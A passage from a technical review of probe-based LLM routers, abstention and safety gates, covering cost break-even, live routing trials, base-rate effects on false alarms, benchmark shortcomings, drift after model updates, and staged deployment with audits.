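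These figures exclude engineering costs. Suppose a router costs $15,000 to build and test. On the frontier pool, Varshney and colleagues' router saves about 2.8 cents per question compared with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it would recover the $15,000 after about 530,000 questions. If the operator accepts 90% of deepseek-v4-flash's accuracy, Milios and Pal's router saves about 0.045 cents per LiveCodeBench problem after paying for the scout. It would take about 34 million problems to recover the same amount, and by then the operator would probably have changed at least one of the models and collected new labels.

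## From benchmark results to real traffic

The evidence from real traffic is much better for safety gates than for any other use of probes. The table sorts the systems by the strongest evidence published for each.

| Strongest published evidence | Systems | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Live traffic, in a shadow deployment | Anthropic's two-stage gate for Claude | The share of flags that were correct |
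| Recorded user prompts, for part of the test | The Gemini probes of Kramár and colleagues | Error rates from the live system |
| Benchmarks and small test sets | The probes for declining questions, skipping reasoning and routing, and the gates on open models | Real users |

None of the studies of probe-based routing or abstention described so far includes a live trial, so their savings and error rates are only estimates of what an operator would get.

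### Live trials of routers without probes

Two live trials of simpler routers give some idea of how results change outside a benchmark. *RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes an eight-week pilot in a company's customer-service division, with about 5,000 queries a day. A small text classifier chose among four models, and the system tried the next model up if an answer looked uncertain. This cut inference costs by 58%, close to the 62% predicted by simulating production traffic.

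The prediction was much better than the benchmark result. On the six benchmark tasks, the system cost 84% less than sending every query to GPT-4 Turbo. It saved 78% to 85% on tasks such as identifying what a customer wants, but only 42% to 47% on writing replies and summaries, so the total saving depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The evidence on speed is weaker. The abstract says the pilot cut 99th-percentile latency from 1,847 to 387 milliseconds, but the main results table gives the same figures as simulation results.

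*CascadeRec* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller saving from a month-long trial on a financial planning service. A cheap language model ranks documents to recommend, and a simple rule sends some requests to a more expensive procedure. This cost about 10% less than the previous policy, which treated all requests alike, but the figure includes the effects of other changes launched at the same time. The researchers report no loss of quality so far but give no confidence interval.

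Offline tests by Zhao and colleagues show that spending more computation on users with short histories can worsen their rankings, even though these users are hard to serve and might seem to need it. On Amazon shopping data, a ranking without any language model scored 0.507 for users with one recorded interaction. One cheap language model lowered this to 0.356, and extra computation lowered it further to 0.337, probably because the prompt contained too little information about the user. Zhao and colleagues therefore based the production rule on gains measured separately for each group of users.

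### Rare attacks and common false alarms

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A gate that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 900 harmful requests and 99,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. On a benchmark where half the prompts are harmful, 99% of the same gate's flags would be correct.

If the service refuses every flagged request, it turns away about 111 harmless requests for each attack it stops. If the gate instead escalates flagged requests to a second classifier, that classifier processes only about 1% of the traffic. Suppose it confirms 95% of the attacks it receives and clears 99% of the harmless requests. The system then blocks 855 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests, so nearly half of its refusals are correct, but it misses 45 more attacks than refusing every flagged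 request would.

That is probably too optimistic, because the only harmless requests that reach the second classifier are those the probe has already flagged. If the classifier clears 90% of them, the system blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, and only 8% of its refusals are correct. Even so, it makes only a tenth as many false refusals as the gate would alone.

Without a second stage, the gate would need a false positive rate of about 0.009% for half of its flags to be correct. A small benchmark can't show that a gate's rate is that low. Some of Schwarz's gates flagged none of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, but a gate with a true rate of 1.2% would also flag none about one time in 20, and it would flag 120,000 harmless requests here. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.009% would require testing the gate on about 33,000 harmless requests and getting no flags.

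An operator can set a threshold for a fixed flag rate without labelling any requests:

1. Score a large random sample of ordinary traffic.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Put the threshold at the score that gives the desired rate. For 0.1% of 100,000 requests, this is the 100th highest.

If an operator sets the probe's threshold to flag 0.1% of a sample of real requests, the flag rate is close to the false positive rate, because almost all ordinary requests are harmless. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 100,000 contains about ten attacks, so roughly 90 or more of the 100 flagged requests are harmless. The sample has to be large, though. With 100,000 requests, the true flag rate will usually be between 0.08% and 0.12%. With 1,000, the threshold depends on a single request, and the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.4%.

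This procedure fixes how many requests the gate flags, but the operator still needs labelled attacks to find out how many it catches.

### What router benchmarks measure

A router can do well on a benchmark by recognising which dataset a question comes from, without assessing the question itself. *LLMRouterBench* tests for this. It uses a pool of 20 small models with 15 datasets and a pool of 13 large models with 10 datasets, with about 24,000 prompts in total. It trains routers on 70% of the prompts and tests them on the other 30%, which come from the same datasets, and repeats this with five random splits.

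They compare the routers with a "Dataset Oracle", which finds the most accurate model for each dataset and uses it for all of that dataset's questions. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* gives its average accuracy, shown here with the three averages quoted earlier:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 68.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% |
| Perfect choice for each question | 91.6% |

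A table that assigned one model to each dataset would have beaten the best router by 1.2 points. This table's entries were chosen with hindsight, so one built without it would do slightly worse. Even so, the routers' gain over the best single model could come entirely from recognising types of question. They did poorly where judging the individual question mattered most. When at most three of the 20 small models could answer a question, two of the leading routers picked one of those models less than a quarter of the time.

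*The Routing Plateau* reports a similar result for 21 routers on five benchmarks. The top five routers differed by 0.22 points on average, and the best was 10.6 to 29.4 points below perfect routing. The gap persisted within single domains such as mathematics, so recognising the domain isn't enough to close it. Ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and fine-tuning together raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

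These evaluations cover text-based routers, and routers that use activations might do better. The best evidence is that the scout cut costs on a mixture of benchmarks, even compared with a router that was given each question's benchmark. But it did so at the same accuracy, so this doesn't show that a probe can find the one model that will answer a difficult question correctly.

The choice of datasets also affects the result. According to *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026), 57 of the 64 tasks in RouterBench come from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, which few users would send to a chatbot. Rankings of commercial routers also vary between benchmarks. *RouterArena* (2025) compared 12 routers and found that the commercial ones tended to be more accurate and much more expensive. In *LLMRouterBench*, the only commercial router tested scored about 25% below the best single model,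 although it chose from its own, larger set of models.

Small gains can also be noise. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* reports that 5.37% of scores changed when 14 models answered the same 294 questions twice with identical settings. When an answer counted as correct only if the model was right in both runs, the best single model failed 29 questions that another model got right. Using one model for each type of task, chosen on these same questions, recovered 21 of the 29, and choosing by language as well recovered two more. That left six questions on which a learned router could have helped.

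### Why real traffic could make routing worth more or less

Real requests arrive without a dataset label, so an operator can't use the per-dataset table directly. This makes a router more valuable, since it can learn to recognise the types of request. A simple text classifier might also be able to do this, so it should be one of the baselines.

Real traffic may also contain more easy requests. Suppose a strong model costs $10 per 1,000 queries and a cheap one costs $1. The table compares a hard benchmark with easier traffic, assuming a perfect router that calls the strong model only when it can answer and the cheap one can't.

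| | Hard benchmark | Easier traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Both models answer correctly | 40% | 80% |
| Only the strong model does | 40% | 10% |
| Neither does | 20% | 10% |
| Cost with a perfect router | $4.60 | $1.90 |
| Saving against the strong model | 54% | 81% |
| Accuracy lost by always using the cheap model | 40 points | 10 points |

When more requests are easy, routing saves more compared with sending everything to the strong model, but sending everything to the cheap model also becomes a better alternative. The router has to find the one query in ten that needs the strong model, and an imperfect router could miss many of these queries.

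Other requests, such as drafting a letter or giving advice, have no single right answer. A correctness probe needs answers labelled right or wrong, so for these requests the operator has to use ratings from people or another model instead. Summaries of these ratings can hide a loss in quality. Guo and colleagues report that 74.5% of their router's written answers matched or exceeded the frontier model's, but most of those were ties. The raters preferred the frontier model's answer in about 26% of cases and the router's in about 10%.

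### What changes after launch

A change in who uses the service can alter the flag rate even if the probe stays the same. The preferred Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of everyday coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. If security questions grew from 1% to 10% of a coding service's traffic, its flag rate would rise from about 0.8% to 1.3%. Longer prompts can worsen a probe's results more, as they did for the Gemini probe that used plain attention pooling.

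Guo and colleagues tested their text-based router on changed traffic. They had set its thresholds to accept an inadequate answer for at most 5% of queries. On queries from a different domain, the rate rose to 8.1%, because the conformal guarantee holds only if new queries resemble the calibration set. Harder queries raised the cost by about a third. Probes have the same weakness. Their thresholds often fail before their rankings do, as happened when Lavi and colleagues applied an unanswerability probe to another dataset.

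New model weights, quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory) and a new system prompt all change the activations. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of them. If a model update raises every score by 0.3 standard deviations, the gate flags 0.26% of harmless requests, or 26,000 in 10 million instead of 10,000. The AUROC doesn't change, because every score rises by the same amount. A real update would probably also change the order of the scores, and then a new threshold would not be enough to correct for the update.

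The experiments described so far did not measure a probe before and after such an update, so operators have to test the effect themselves. A separate encoder avoids part of the problem because its activations stay the same when a candidate model changes. But the labels become outdated if the new version of the candidate succeeds on different questions.

Prices can change even faster. Milios and Pal found that the billed price of deepseek-v4-flash roughly doubled between two rounds of data collection. gpt-oss-120b cost between $0.17 and $0.60 per million output tokens, depending on the provider. A router that subtracts predicted cost from the value of a right answer can use a new price immediately, but a router with a fixed threshold for calling the stronger model needs a new threshold.

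New candidate models need new probes, but these may require few labels. Milios and Pal held out one model at a time and predicted its success and answer length by adjusting the predictions for the other candidates. With ten labelled problems for the new model, the router saved 19% to 27% on four datasets and about 10% on a fifth. An existing method for adding models saved 3% to 17%, but the difference was not statistically clear with so few examples.

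### From recorded traffic to a live system

An operator can find most of these problems before they affect users by testing a probe in four stages.

The operator should first test the probe on a random sample of recorded requests, using the same serving software and system prompt as the live service. Training on earlier weeks and testing on later ones shows how quickly the probe goes out of date. Each user's requests should appear in only one of the two sets, so that users seen in training don't inflate the test score. For a router, the operator also has to run every candidate model on the sample and compare the router with the best single model, a table that assigns a model to each task type, and a random mix of models. Savings of a few percent need to be confirmed with repeated runs, since the total bill in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* differed by 3.8% between two identical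 runs.

A shadow deployment then shows the actual flag rate, escalation rate and added delay, how often the software fails to produce a score, and whether live scores have the same distribution as those in the recorded sample. It can't show whether a router chose well unless the operator also runs the model the router would have chosen, at least on a sample of queries.

The operator can then run a small live trial to measure how people respond. Users, rather than individual requests, should be randomly assigned to a group with or without the probe, so that someone who rewords a declined question stays in the same group. Useful measures include repeated questions, complaints, total cost and the longest delays. If the probe is a safety gate, both groups should keep the existing protections.

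The trial also has to be large enough to detect a loss of quality. The service in the *CascadeRec* trial receives about 1,000 requests a day, so a month would provide about 15,000 for each of two equal groups. If users are satisfied with 90% of answers, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 0.7 percentage points. For a type of user who sends a tenth of the requests, it is about 2 points. Both margins would be wider if the calculation accounted for requests from the same person tending to have similar outcomes.

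After launch, the operator needs to audit a random sample of queries, because the system's own decisions hide some of its mistakes. A router's logs contain the answer from the model it chose, but not the answers the other models would have given. To collect those, the operator can send 1% of queries to every candidate model. At Milios and Pal's prices for LiveCodeBench, this would add about 6 cents per 1,000 queries, or 13% of what the router saves when it reaches 90% of deepseek-v4-flash's accuracy. To check abstention, the system can answer a random sample of declined questions without showing users the answers, and a reviewer can count how many would have been right.

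The audit also needs enough examples to show whether the system meets the operator's error limit. Guo and colleagues measured an error rate of 4.2% on 500 examples, which gives a 95% interval of 2.5% to 6.6%. An operator with a 5% limit couldn't tell from this result whether the system met it. With 2,000 examples at the same error rate, the interval would be about 3.4% to 5.2%.

Missed attacks are much harder to find this way. In the example with 10 million requests, the gate passes 100 attacks among 9.9 million requests, so a random audit of 10,000 passed requests has only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. Auditing requests that scored just below the threshold is more efficient. If the 100,000 closest ones contain half of the missed attacks, auditing 10,000 of them would find about five, and the operator can multiply by ten to estimate the total in that range. A smaller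 random sample from the rest, along with known attacks that testers send through the live system, can reveal attacks that the probe scores very low.

The flag rate needs no labels and can serve as a daily alarm. A gate that normally flags 0.1% of a million daily requests will flag between about 940 and 1,060 on most days, so the jump to 2,600 in the model-update example would be obvious within hours. The operator should find the cause before resetting the threshold. If the system automatically raised the threshold to keep the flag rate constant, a wave of real attacks would make the gate more lenient. A new threshold may be enough if an audit shows that the probe still ranks requests well. Otherwise, the probe needs new training data and another shadow deployment.
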